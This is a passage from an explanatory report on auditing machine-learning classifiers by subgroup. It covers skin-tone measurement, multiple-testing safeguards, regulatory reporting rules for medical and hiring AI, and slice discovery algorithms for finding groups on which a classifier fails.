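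The choice of skin-tone scale matters too. The Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, and dermatologists first used it in mostly white populations. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that people, especially those with darker skin, find it less inclusive than other scales, and that it doesn't capture differences in hue. The newer Monk scale has ten tones instead of six and is based on visible colour.

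Raters often disagree on the exact skin tone even when a scale offers more tones. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) compared different people's ratings of the same 1,000 faces on the Monk scale. The raters chose the same tone in 38.8% of cases and were within one tone of each other in 88%. Such labels are good enough for comparing light skin with dark, but not for comparing neighbouring tones. Matias and colleagues also warn that a person with the darkest tone can look like tone 3 under intense light. If a classifier failed on an overexposed photograph of that person, an auditor might record the failure in a lighter-skinned group.

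Measuring instruments disagree as well. Many researchers use the individual typology angle,

$$\mathrm{ITA} = \frac{180^\circ}{\pi}\,\arctan\!\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)$$

where $L^*$ is the lightness of the skin and $b^*$ its yellowness. A lower angle means darker skin. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device gave consistent readings when they repeated the measurement, but one read about 36 degrees lower than the other on average. One participant reported having the lightest Fitzpatrick type, while that device's reading corresponded to the darkest.

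No accepted reference method can show which device measures skin tone correctly. Draft US guidance requires at least 12.5% of participants in oximeter trials to have an individual typology angle, a measure of skin tone, below −50°, so whether a trial complies can depend on the device used to measure the angle. An auditor who defines groups by measured skin tone therefore needs to name the device as well as the cut-offs.

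Some attributes are private, and an auditor may not be able to ask for them. Barocas and colleagues note that people may object to an evaluation of their group whatever its benefits, partly because others could misuse the data. Guessing someone's group from a photograph imposes a label on them and may be wrong.

When a program guesses who belongs to a group, its mistakes distort results most for small groups. Suppose it guesses correctly for 95% of members and 95% of non-members, and the group is 5% of the population. Half of the people it labels as members are not members. If a classifier is wrong about 20% of real members and 2% of everyone else, its measured error for the labelled group will be 11% rather than 20%, assuming the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the guessing program's.

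The same category label can mean different things in different countries. In Britain, "Asian" usually refers to people with roots in South Asia, while in the United States it more often refers to people with roots in East Asia. Error rates for "Asian" people in the two countries may therefore describe different populations.

Labels for conditions have similar problems. Patel and Jung counted a recording as rainy if its written description contained the word "rain", which doesn't distinguish falling rain from a wet road.

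### Before or after seeing the results

Fixing the groups in advance makes the statistical results more trustworthy. If a classifier serves all 240 pairs in the example equally well and an auditor tests each for a difference at the usual 5% level, about 12 pairs will appear to differ by chance. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results, a practice known as HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known").

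Their software limits the number of tests by letting users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. It also requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The p-value of a gap is the chance of seeing one at least that large if the groups did not really differ. With 30 groups on the list and an overall error level of 5%, the clearest gap needs a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. With all 15,624 groups, it would need one below 0.0000032, so evaluators can confirm much smaller gaps with a short list.

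A list fixed in advance also makes the evaluator accountable. A developer who chooses groups after seeing the results can leave out the worst one or merge it with a larger group. Patel and Jung guarded against this by writing down and dating their conditions, limits and predictions before they computed any outcome. They decided only later to count recordings as well as frames, and their paper says so. The addition changed the conclusion, because the share of tests that gave a clear answer fell from 70% when they counted frames to 2% when they counted recordings. An auditor should be free to add analyses later, as long as readers can tell which ones were planned.

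But testing a fixed list of groups finds only the failures that somebody suspected. An algorithm that groups similar cases can find others, as happened with the X-rays that showed support devices. Auditors can also search by simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes software that generates scene layouts and flags any in which the navigation system violates a safety boundary. An auditor can then add the flagged scenarios to the list for the next test.

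An auditor can do both by keeping some data out of the search. Before opening the test set, they publish a dated list of perhaps 30 groups drawn from all four approaches, along with the metrics, threshold, labelling method and minimum group size for reporting. They then split the 20,000 cases in half by patient, site or recording, to keep near-identical cases together, and seal one half. They search the open half freely, with about 625 cases per pair, and define any suspicious group so that someone could identify its members without knowing the classifier's answers.

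After adding these groups to the list with a new date, the auditor opens the sealed half. The original 30 groups can be tested on all 20,000 cases, because the auditor chose them before seeing any results, but the newly found groups can be tested only on the sealed half. The auditor corrects for the total number of tests and reports every group on the list, including those with inconclusive results.

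The auditor can use the sealed half for only one such test. After seeing its results, the auditor needs fresh data to confirm anything found later. The sealed half may also have too few cases from a rare group, and the auditor then has to collect more before confirming or dismissing the failure.

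## Which rules require results by group, and are they reported?

As of December 2026, few rules in force require developers to measure accuracy by group, and most public documents about medical AI don't report it. The EU has postponed its requirement until at least December 2027. The two most relevant documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are nonbinding drafts. New York City's law on hiring software is in force, but it requires a comparison of selection rates across groups, not of accuracy. The international standard for biometric tests is voluntary.

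| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who picks the groups | Minimum score | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 and Annex IV | Law, but not yet applicable | Developer | None | No provision |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft | Manufacturer, from a suggested list | None | "Reasonable numbers" of patients |
| FDA guidance on pulse oximeters | Draft | FDA | Limits on error and on gaps | At least a quarter of participants in each group |
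| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | City | None | Auditor may leave out categories under 2% |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Published, voluntary | Tester | None | Tester estimates the uncertainty |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and policing. Under Article 13, a developer must give instructions to the organisations that use its system. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires these instructions to describe, "when appropriate", how well the system works for the "specific persons or groups of persons" it is meant to be used on. Annex IV lists what a developer's technical documentation for regulators must contain, including "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons".

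The developer therefore chooses the groups and makes the first judgement about when a breakdown is appropriate. Both passages also cover only groups of people, not scanners or types of terrain. Another clause of Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions to describe any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy. A developer that knew its program did worse on one manufacturer's scanners would have to disclose that. But the clause sets no standard for how thoroughly a developer must look for such circumstances.

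These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 27 July 2026, delayed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary technical standards and support are ready first, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

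### The FDA's draft on AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more specific about groups than the AI Act. It recommends that manufacturers plan their subgroup analysis before a study and generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment, such as camera brand. Where relevant, they should add user skill and device settings. This list would have covered the scanner failures described earlier, but it includes race rather than skin tone.

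The draft sets no minimum score for any group. Manufacturers propose their own criteria for success and justify them clinically. If a device performs poorly in one group, the FDA may still conclude that it is unsafe for those patients and narrow its approved use.

A manufacturer that claims a particular level of performance in a group needs enough patients from that group to support the claim statistically. If it makes no such claim, it only needs to try to include a reasonable number of them, so that "any reported results have meaning and context". A manufacturer with no demographic data can omit results by group, but it should explain why it has no data, justify evaluating the device without them, and describe how it has controlled the resulting risks.

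The draft also describes plans for monitoring a device after it is sold, including monitoring for changes in the mix of patients. But the FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for devices that take the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Nearly all AI devices take this route, so a device could reach hospitals with a different mix of patients without anyone having to check its performance there by group.

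### The FDA's draft on pulse oximeters

In *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the FDA chooses the groups and limits the gap in results between them. Manufacturers would test at least 150 healthy volunteers, lowering their oxygen levels in a laboratory and comparing at least 3,000 readings with blood samples. Staff would sort the volunteers into three groups by skin tone on the Monk scale: 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. Each group would include at least a quarter of the volunteers and be at least 40% men and at least 40% women.

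A device would meet the recommended criteria if it passed three tests:

- The root mean square error over all volunteers is below 3 percentage points.
- The average errors of any two skin-tone groups differ by less than 3.5 points at true oxygen levels of 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points above 85%.
- The same limits hold for a 100-degree difference in the individual typology angle, measured where the sensor touches the skin.

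The manufacturer has to show each result with statistical confidence, so a measured gap just below the limit would not be enough.

These limits still allow a large difference in missed cases. If readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in every group, but average 1 point too high for darker skin, the device is within the limits. At a true oxygen level of 92%, the chance of a reading above 94% is then 21% with lighter skin and 34% with darker skin. A limit on the miss rate at the cut-offs patients use would address this difference more directly.

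The FDA has proposed a label statement that devices that pass could carry, saying they perform comparably across skin tones. Some manufacturers already advertise such results. Philips (2026) announced a new sensor whose accuracy differed by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin at oxygen levels of 85% to 100%. The announcement gives no comparison for lower levels, where the FDA allows a larger gap and laboratory studies have found the largest differences.

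Both drafts date from January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA put the AI guidance among its top priorities for completion in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, but placed the oximeter guidance in a second tier, which it publishes only if resources permit. The 2013 oximeter guidance stays in place until the FDA finalizes the new one.

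### Selection rates and biometric tests

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially assists employers in hiring or promotion. An employer may use it only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. The city's rules fix the groups as categories of sex, categories of race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For each category, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

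$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}$$

If the software selects 30% of one category and 50% of the category with the highest selection rate, the ratio is 0.6. For software that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each category that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio for employers.

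An impact ratio does not measure accuracy. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified. The software selects all 50 qualified applicants from the first group. From the second, it selects 25 qualified and 25 unqualified applicants. The impact ratio is 1 for both groups, but the software is right about everyone in the first and only half of the people in the second. Measuring that difference requires knowing who was qualified, and employers rarely learn this about people they reject.

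Auditors may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify this and still publish the category's size and selection rate. A percentage is an odd cut-off because statistical reliability depends mainly on the number of people in the category. An auditor may leave out a category of 999 people in an audit of 50,000 applicants, although that is enough for a precise estimate, but must include a category of four in an audit of 200.

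The biometric standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, sets out how to test for and report differences in performance, including error rates, between demographic groups. It also covers how to establish who belongs to each group. The standard has no pass mark, so a test of a face recognition program can fully comply even if it finds a large gap between groups. Testing to the standard is compulsory only if a law or a buyer requires it.

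### What device makers publish

Bissoto and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than 4% of approved US medical AI devices provided information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors and fewer than 19% on age. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a review of 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023 with matching figures. That review examined the public summaries of the evidence behind each approval to see whom the studies represented. The percentages therefore seem to count summaries that described the patients. A summary can report how many patients were Black without reporting how well the device worked for them.

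In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries of 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found performance results by group for only 60 of them (8.7%). Results were given by sex for 49 devices, by age for 37, by race or ethnicity for 17 and by skin tone for one. Only 24% of the summaries gave even an overall sensitivity. Among studies that stated their size, the median had 300 participants, and a group that made up 5% of the participants in a study of that size would have had 15 members.

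Results by group were reported for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared later. The FDA's 2021 recommendations for more transparency and monitoring of bias may have contributed to the increase. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices authorised in 2024 and finds that 15.5% of summaries reported race or ethnicity. This is well above the older figure, but both figures describe who took part, not results by group.

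A similar change followed the 2013 oximeter guidance, which recommended testing on people with a range of skin tones. In an analysis reported by the trade magazine Sleep Review, at least one of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour appeared in 4.1% of FDA clearance summaries before the guidance and in 25% of those since 2016. A summary can mention one of these terms without giving results by group, so the share that gave them is probably lower. Voluntary guidance may have helped in both cases, but most summaries still left the information out.

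All these reviews rely on public summaries, which may omit results that a manufacturer gave the FDA. Medical journals are another source. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies that tested 252 marketed radiology products on patients. Only 83 studies (15%) gave results by sex, age or race. Results by race were the rarest, and eight studies gave both these results and the number of patients in each group. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to include a breakdown.

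Without results by group, readers can rule out very little. Walston and colleagues illustrate this with Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray program whose sensitivity averaged 84% across its studies. They apply the limit derived earlier from a group's share of cases. If women are 47% of the patients, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. If Asian patients are 14%, sensitivity for them could be zero. These are mathematical limits, and nothing suggests that the program does this badly.

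Public documents in Japan contain even less. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product with results by age, sex or ethnicity, and only three (15%) with results by scanner manufacturer. One of these, a program for finding lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers.

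### Why developers leave results out

The reviewers counted missing results but did not ask manufacturers for their reasons. One common explanation is that data on patients' characteristics are missing. Bissoto and colleagues point out that recording these characteristics takes time and staff, and that privacy concerns limit what hospitals collect. This is a serious obstacle to reporting results by race, income and skin tone, but it explains much less for sex. In the radiology review, 366 studies recorded patients' sex, but only 59 of them gave results by sex. Patient privacy also does not explain why 17 of 20 Japanese products lacked results by scanner, since a scanner's manufacturer is not personal information.

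Privacy law restricts the collection of sensitive data more than the publication of group results. A sensitivity calculated for 500 women reveals almost nothing about any one of them, although a result for three people might reveal more. European developers have had particular difficulty because data protection law limits the use of information on race and health, even to check a system for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment extends the legal basis for some of this checking. The amendment removes part of the privacy objection, but patients can still decline to give this information.

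Small numbers are a better reason for caution. A result from 15 patients can be too high or too low by chance, and a manufacturer may fear that readers will mistake a chance result for a real failure. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis programs may be too small to compare men and women. But researchers can combine small groups from many studies if each study publishes its results and patient counts. Of the 67 studies that gave results by age, 27 left out the number of patients in each age group, which makes their results much harder to combine.

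Liability is the hardest reason to check, since companies have little incentive to admit to it. A published gap could help an injured patient's lawyers or a competitor's sales staff. But a manufacturer that finds a gap and doesn't disclose it may later be accused of failing to warn doctors, and stating the limitation on the label gives some protection against that. The radiology review is a weak test of whether companies suppress unfavorable results. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were about as likely as others to give results by group (odds ratio 1.01), but the confidence interval of 0.49 to 1.92 means a sizeable effect in either direction is possible.

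Requiring every manufacturer to report results by group would at least remove the disadvantage of being the only one to publish a gap between groups. Walston and colleagues see a vicious circle in which regulators lack the data to base rules on, and companies publish little data because no rules require it. Confidential testing doesn't break the circle if only the people who ordered the test see the results. British police chiefs, for example, knew their face search program was biased for over a year before the ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about it.

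## Can software find failing groups that nobody named?

The rules on reporting cover only groups that a regulator or developer has already named. Slice discovery algorithms look for others by searching test cases for groups in which a classifier makes many errors and whose members are recognisably similar. The similarity requirement is necessary because the classifier's mistakes, taken together, always form a group with 100% error. These algorithms find real failures, but they miss many of the failures that researchers plant to test them, and people often misread the groups they return.

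This search addresses hidden stratification, in which one label, such as "lung cancer", covers several distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. A classifier can fail on one kind while its overall results look good.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term with an example from chest X-rays. A classifier detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the cases it missed noticed that many of these patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients who were already being treated, although the untreated patients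 were the ones in danger. Finding this pattern took a specialist's time and depended on the specialist noticing it, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

### Searching recorded attributes

If a dataset records attributes such as age or weather, an algorithm can search combinations of them for groups with high error. Two well-known programs do this. According to *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), Slice Finder limits false discoveries as it searches, and SliceLine uses linear algebra to search large numbers of combinations.

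Such a search doesn't have to examine every combination, because adding a condition to a group can only remove cases from it. If "older people in fog" has fewer cases than the minimum size, the algorithm can skip every narrower group inside it. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) places SliceLine among the tools that use ideas from frequent itemset mining, a family of methods built around this kind of shortcut.

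Counting errors allows more pruning. If a group $g$ contains $m_g$ errors, no narrower group inside it can contain more. So the error rate of any narrower group $h$ with at least $s$ cases satisfies

$$e_h \le \frac{m_g}{s}$$

Suppose the classifier makes 60 errors in fog and the minimum group size is 200 cases. Then no group within fog can have an error rate above 30%. If the algorithm has already found enough groups with error rates above 40%, it can ignore fog and every combination that includes it.

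Every group found this way comes with an exact definition, such as "women on scanner B". But the search can use only what someone recorded. It could not have found the collapsed lungs without drains, because the dataset had no label for drains.

### Clustering a network's internal representations

Images usually come with few recorded attributes. However, a neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and similar images tend to get similar numbers. An algorithm can look for groups in these numbers instead of in the recorded attributes.

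Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, built a method called GEORGE on this idea. They train a classifier in the standard way and take each image's representation from the last layer before the output. After reducing these representations to fewer dimensions, they cluster the images within each class, so benign skin lesions, for example, are never mixed with malignant ones. The algorithm picks the number of clusters by checking how much closer each image is to its own cluster than to the next. It also splits large clusters further, because ordinary clustering often missed small groups, which tend to be the ones that fail. The researchers then measure accuracy in each cluster and train a new classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster.

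Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect failing groups to show up in the representation. The classifier's answer depends only on these numbers, so if two groups within a class had identical distributions of them, the classifier would do equally well on both. A large accuracy gap therefore implies that the groups differ. More precisely, if $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two distributions and $R$ is any region of the representation, then

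$$|e_1 - e_2| \le \max_R |P_1(R) - P_2(R)|$$

If the error rates of two equally common groups differ by 40 percentage points, some rule based on the representation alone can tell their members apart at least 70% of the time. But that rule may only check whether the classifier was wrong, which wouldn't help anyone recognise the group.

Clustering sometimes finds these groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on X-rays of collapsed lungs. Chest drains were present in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method failed to separate images with metal implants, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

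The Spotlight method (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) searches the network's final hidden layer for a connected region where the classifier does badly, instead of dividing all the cases into clusters.

### Domino's mixture model

GEORGE forms its clusters first and checks their error afterwards. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, include the errors in the clustering itself. Their representation comes from a separate model such as CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text and places both in the same space. Domino then assumes that every case belongs to one of $k$ hidden groups and looks for the groups that make the data most probable. It maximises

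$$\ell = \sum_{i} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is the $j$-th group, $z_i$ is the representation of case $i$, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the classifier's answer.

Raising the weight $\gamma$ makes Domino's groups more consistent in error but less coherent. When $\gamma$ is zero, Domino ignores the labels and answers and groups cases only by their representations. At very high values, the groups approach the four cells of the confusion matrix, and their members may look nothing alike. Suppose an image's appearance fits group A four times as well as group B, but its label and answer together fit B twice as well as A. If the groups are equally large, Domino favours A when $\gamma$ is 1. When $\gamma$ is 3, the factor of two is cubed to eight, which outweighs the four, so Domino favours B.

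Domino can also suggest a name for a group. It averages the representations in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. On natural photographs, the top phrase was the correct name or a synonym for 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the type of failure.

### Groups that come with a name

Other methods start from words, so each group has a description from the outset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, explain that HiBug2 uses a vision-language model to tag every object in an image, then searches for combinations of tags associated with errors. The search is the same as one over recorded attributes, except that a model supplies the attributes.

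Zhang and colleagues object that separate tags can't easily express how objects relate to each other. In their method, a language model proposes whole conditions, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a vision-language model scores how well each part of an image fits the condition. They keep a condition only if errors become more likely as the fit improves, which helps filter out conditions that the language model hallucinated.

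CB-SLICE, by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), works on concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict a set of concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use those predictions to choose a label. CB-SLICE takes the misclassified cases and finds the concepts that most affect the model's answers. It clusters the cases by the model's scores for these concepts and names each cluster after the concepts that contributed most to forming it.

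The names can help correct an obvious but incomplete explanation. In the Waterbirds photographs, one cluster consisted of land birds that the model had misclassified as water birds. Water backgrounds alone don't fully explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. The model had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for this cluster, and about 94% of the birds with that label are water birds. The method needs a concept bottleneck model and a set of concepts complete enough to describe the failure, so it can't be applied directly to most classifiers already in use.

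### Measuring coherence

Without names, it is hard to say how coherent a group is. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose to measure this by linking each case to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the representation. The manifold compactness of a group $S$ is

$$\mathrm{MC}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if case $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of case $i$, and 0 otherwise. It is the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the group. If $k$ is 10, a score of 6 means that six of a typical member's ten nearest neighbours are fellow members.

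The MCSD algorithm searches for the group of limited size that best combines high error with high compactness. For a pedestrian detector, it returned photographs taken at night, on which the detector's average precision, a summary of its accuracy, was 53.8% compared with 71.4% overall. Among X-rays of healthy patients, it returned images taken from the side, where accuracy was 63.3% compared with 91.0%. The images with the largest errors showed no clear pattern in either case.

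Compactness still depends on the representation, since images that are close together for a network may have nothing in common that a person would recognise. Tests with known answers are more informative than comparisons by compactness, which favour MCSD because it optimises that measure directly.

### Tests with planted groups

Nobody has a full list of a real classifier's failing groups, so researchers create failing groups to test discovery methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made a group rare in the training data, gave some of its members wrong labels, or made the label correlate with another property, as when most photographs of birds also show sky. They then trained a classifier that failed on the group, or simulated one, and checked whether a discovery method could find the group without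 being told about it.

The usual score is precision at 10. For each discovered group, take the ten cases that the method considers the most typical members and count how many belong to the planted group. Each planted group gets the score of the discovered group that matches it best, and the final score is the average:

$$\text{precision at 10} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{\text{number of the top 10 in group } j \text{ that belong to planted group } t}{10}$$

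where $T$ is the number of planted groups. Domino identified the planted group in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but missed it in nearly two-thirds.

Yu and colleagues later compared four methods on the benchmark's 886 public settings. PlaneSpot, like Domino, clusters representations while taking errors into account.

| Why the classifier fails on the planted group | PlaneSpot | Spotlight | Domino | MCSD |
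|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label tied to another property | 26% | 32% | 36% | 47% |
| Rare in training | 18% | 29% | 53% | 61% |
| Wrong labels | 29% | 43% | 52% | 61% |

Konforti and colleagues ran a newer comparison on four datasets, each with two planted or well-known failing groups. MetaShift contains cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, and MNIST-Sum contains pairs of handwritten digits. These are the precision-at-10 scores when each method examined the same type of concept bottleneck model:

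| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 11% | 17% | 21% | 5% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| GEORGE | 22% | 49% | 83% | 17% |
| HiBug2 | 20% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| Domino | 72% | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| CB-SLICE | 78% | 92% | 82% | 95% |

CB-SLICE's lead is partly due to the information it used. Its concepts for Waterbirds included the background, which defines the failing groups, and its concepts for MNIST-Sum included the colour red, which defines one of the planted groups. A hospital looking for an unknown failure would not have a label for the property that defines the failing group.

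A high score can also mislead, because it covers only ten cases per group. Domino scored 72% on Waterbirds, but only 17% of all the cases in its matching groups came from the failing groups, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE. An auditor who computed accuracy over one of Domino's groups would mostly be measuring birds from outside the failing groups.

Some planted failures are also too easy to find. When Eyuboglu and colleagues correlated the label with another property, a baseline that sorted cases into the cells of the confusion matrix outperformed Domino. If a classifier has learned to associate sky with birds, most of its false positives will be pictures of sky without birds, so isolating them doesn't require sophisticated clustering.

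Zhang and colleagues built a more realistic test from the errors of several object detectors and an image segmentation model on about 12,000 photographs. Three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours on the detection and segmentation labels. GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 73%, compared with 63% for the next-best method. But Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside the defined groups with correct answers, so the methods didn't have to distinguish the defined failures from the detectors' many other mistakes.

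### Can people use the results?

A developer who receives 20 pictures still has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can do this. They asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot, or a random draw of the model's errors. For each group, a student described where the model did badly.

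This produced 180 descriptions. Johnson and colleagues then looked for other photographs that matched each one, and found enough to check 136. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

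The students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors, but descriptions that fitted the pictures well were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. This can happen because the algorithms tend to select errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind trees. An algorithm could still return 20 missed giraffes behind trees, and someone looking at those pictures could wrongly conclude that the trees caused the errors.

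The three students who described each group also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups, and for 30% of the groups they gave three different ones. The sample was small and the students were not experts on the subject of the pictures, but a radiologist could be misled in the same way. A discovered group is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests it on fresh data or compares it with decoy groups.

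### Discovered groups in chest X-rays

Bissoto and colleagues applied slice discovery to a realistic medical case, the classifier that missed more than half of enlarged hearts. They fitted a simplified version of Domino to 22,263 validation images, with the number of groups set to 15. They then assigned the 22,281 test images to these groups, so they measured performance on images that had not been used to form the groups. Their version forms groups without the true labels, so a hospital could also use it to sort new, unlabelled images.

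The discovered groups differed from each other much more than groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age, race, camera view and other diseases:

| | 15 discovered groups | 17 groups from recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| Sensitivity | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| AUROC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly from the rest | 11 | 8 |

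To find out what the groups were, Bissoto and colleagues checked which recorded attributes were unusually common in each. The way the image was taken mattered most, for example whether it showed the patient from the front or the side. But the descriptions of seven groups include the word "unknown", and for one of these it is the whole description. Two groups had the same description, "support devices, unknown", but the classifier's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other, so they must differ in something that nobody had recorded.

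In the group with 61% accuracy, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 2%, so the classifier called nearly every image positive. The clustering used the classifier's own answers and could therefore have grouped these images because of the answers they received. When a classifier labels everyone in a group positive, its accuracy there equals the share of people who have the condition. Across the whole test set, the reported figures imply that roughly 58% of the classifier's positive answers were right, so its accuracy in the "worst group" was about the same as that of its positive answers in general.

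The group's AUROC of 0.67 was the only one that differed significantly from the rest, but it isn't conclusive because AUROC tends to fall in any group selected for having similar scores. Some other groups may have low sensitivity for a related reason. If the clustering puts many of the detected cases in one group, missed cases make up a larger share of those in the remaining groups.

Two more groups, with accuracies of 76% and 77%, also contained an unusual number of positive answers. Without these three groups, accuracy ranged from 83% to 92%, a narrower range than for recorded attributes. So the headline comparison overstates how much the discovered groups reveal about patients or images.

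The search still pointed to a feature that the dataset's attributes didn't include. When Bissoto and colleagues looked at the images in the group with 76% accuracy, they kept seeing pacemakers. They obtained pacemaker labels for 200 test images, and the classifier's balanced accuracy on the pacemaker cases was 70.0%, about the same as for all images. Pacemakers may therefore make the classifier more likely to predict yes without lowering its balanced accuracy, though 200 images are too few to be sure.

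### What the search depends on

A different representation can produce different groups from the same images and classifier. Bissoto and colleagues repeated their analysis with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text instead of general ones. The range of accuracy was similar, and the lowest was again 61% in a group of positive answers. But four of the new groups were linked to lung diseases, compared with none before. Another new group consisted of older patients. The group of men with a high body mass index, in which the classifier had found only 10% of enlarged hearts, did not reappear.

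The classifier's own representation is often a poor choice for finding failing groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that using it on photographs lowered precision at 10 by nearly 15 percentage points compared with using the representations of general-purpose models. The difference was much smaller when the classifier had learned a shortcut, probably because a classifier must represent the property it relies on.

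In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that networks learn to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to their task, so their internal representations may omit a quirk of the image signal that causes failures. They therefore clustered X-rays by the balance between broad shading and fine detail, not by these representations. AUROC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size and disease rate, in some cases nearly twice as much. Some of this variation may reflect differences between hospitals, because the test pooled images from four collections.

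An object detector can find one pedestrian in an image and miss another, so a representation of the whole image can't separate the success from the failure. Yan and colleagues therefore represent each detection together with its immediate surroundings. In one of their examples, a detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the surroundings showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

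No choice of representation can make up for missing data. *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out that discovery methods can search only the datasets they are given, which often cover some conditions much better than others. If a railway's test images include no snow, no discovery method will find a failure in snow. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give developers a false sense of security, because a classifier may be failing on groups that the tool did not recover. Even without images of snow, hazard analysis can identify it as a condition to test, but someone then has to collect the images.

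## How many examples does a group need?

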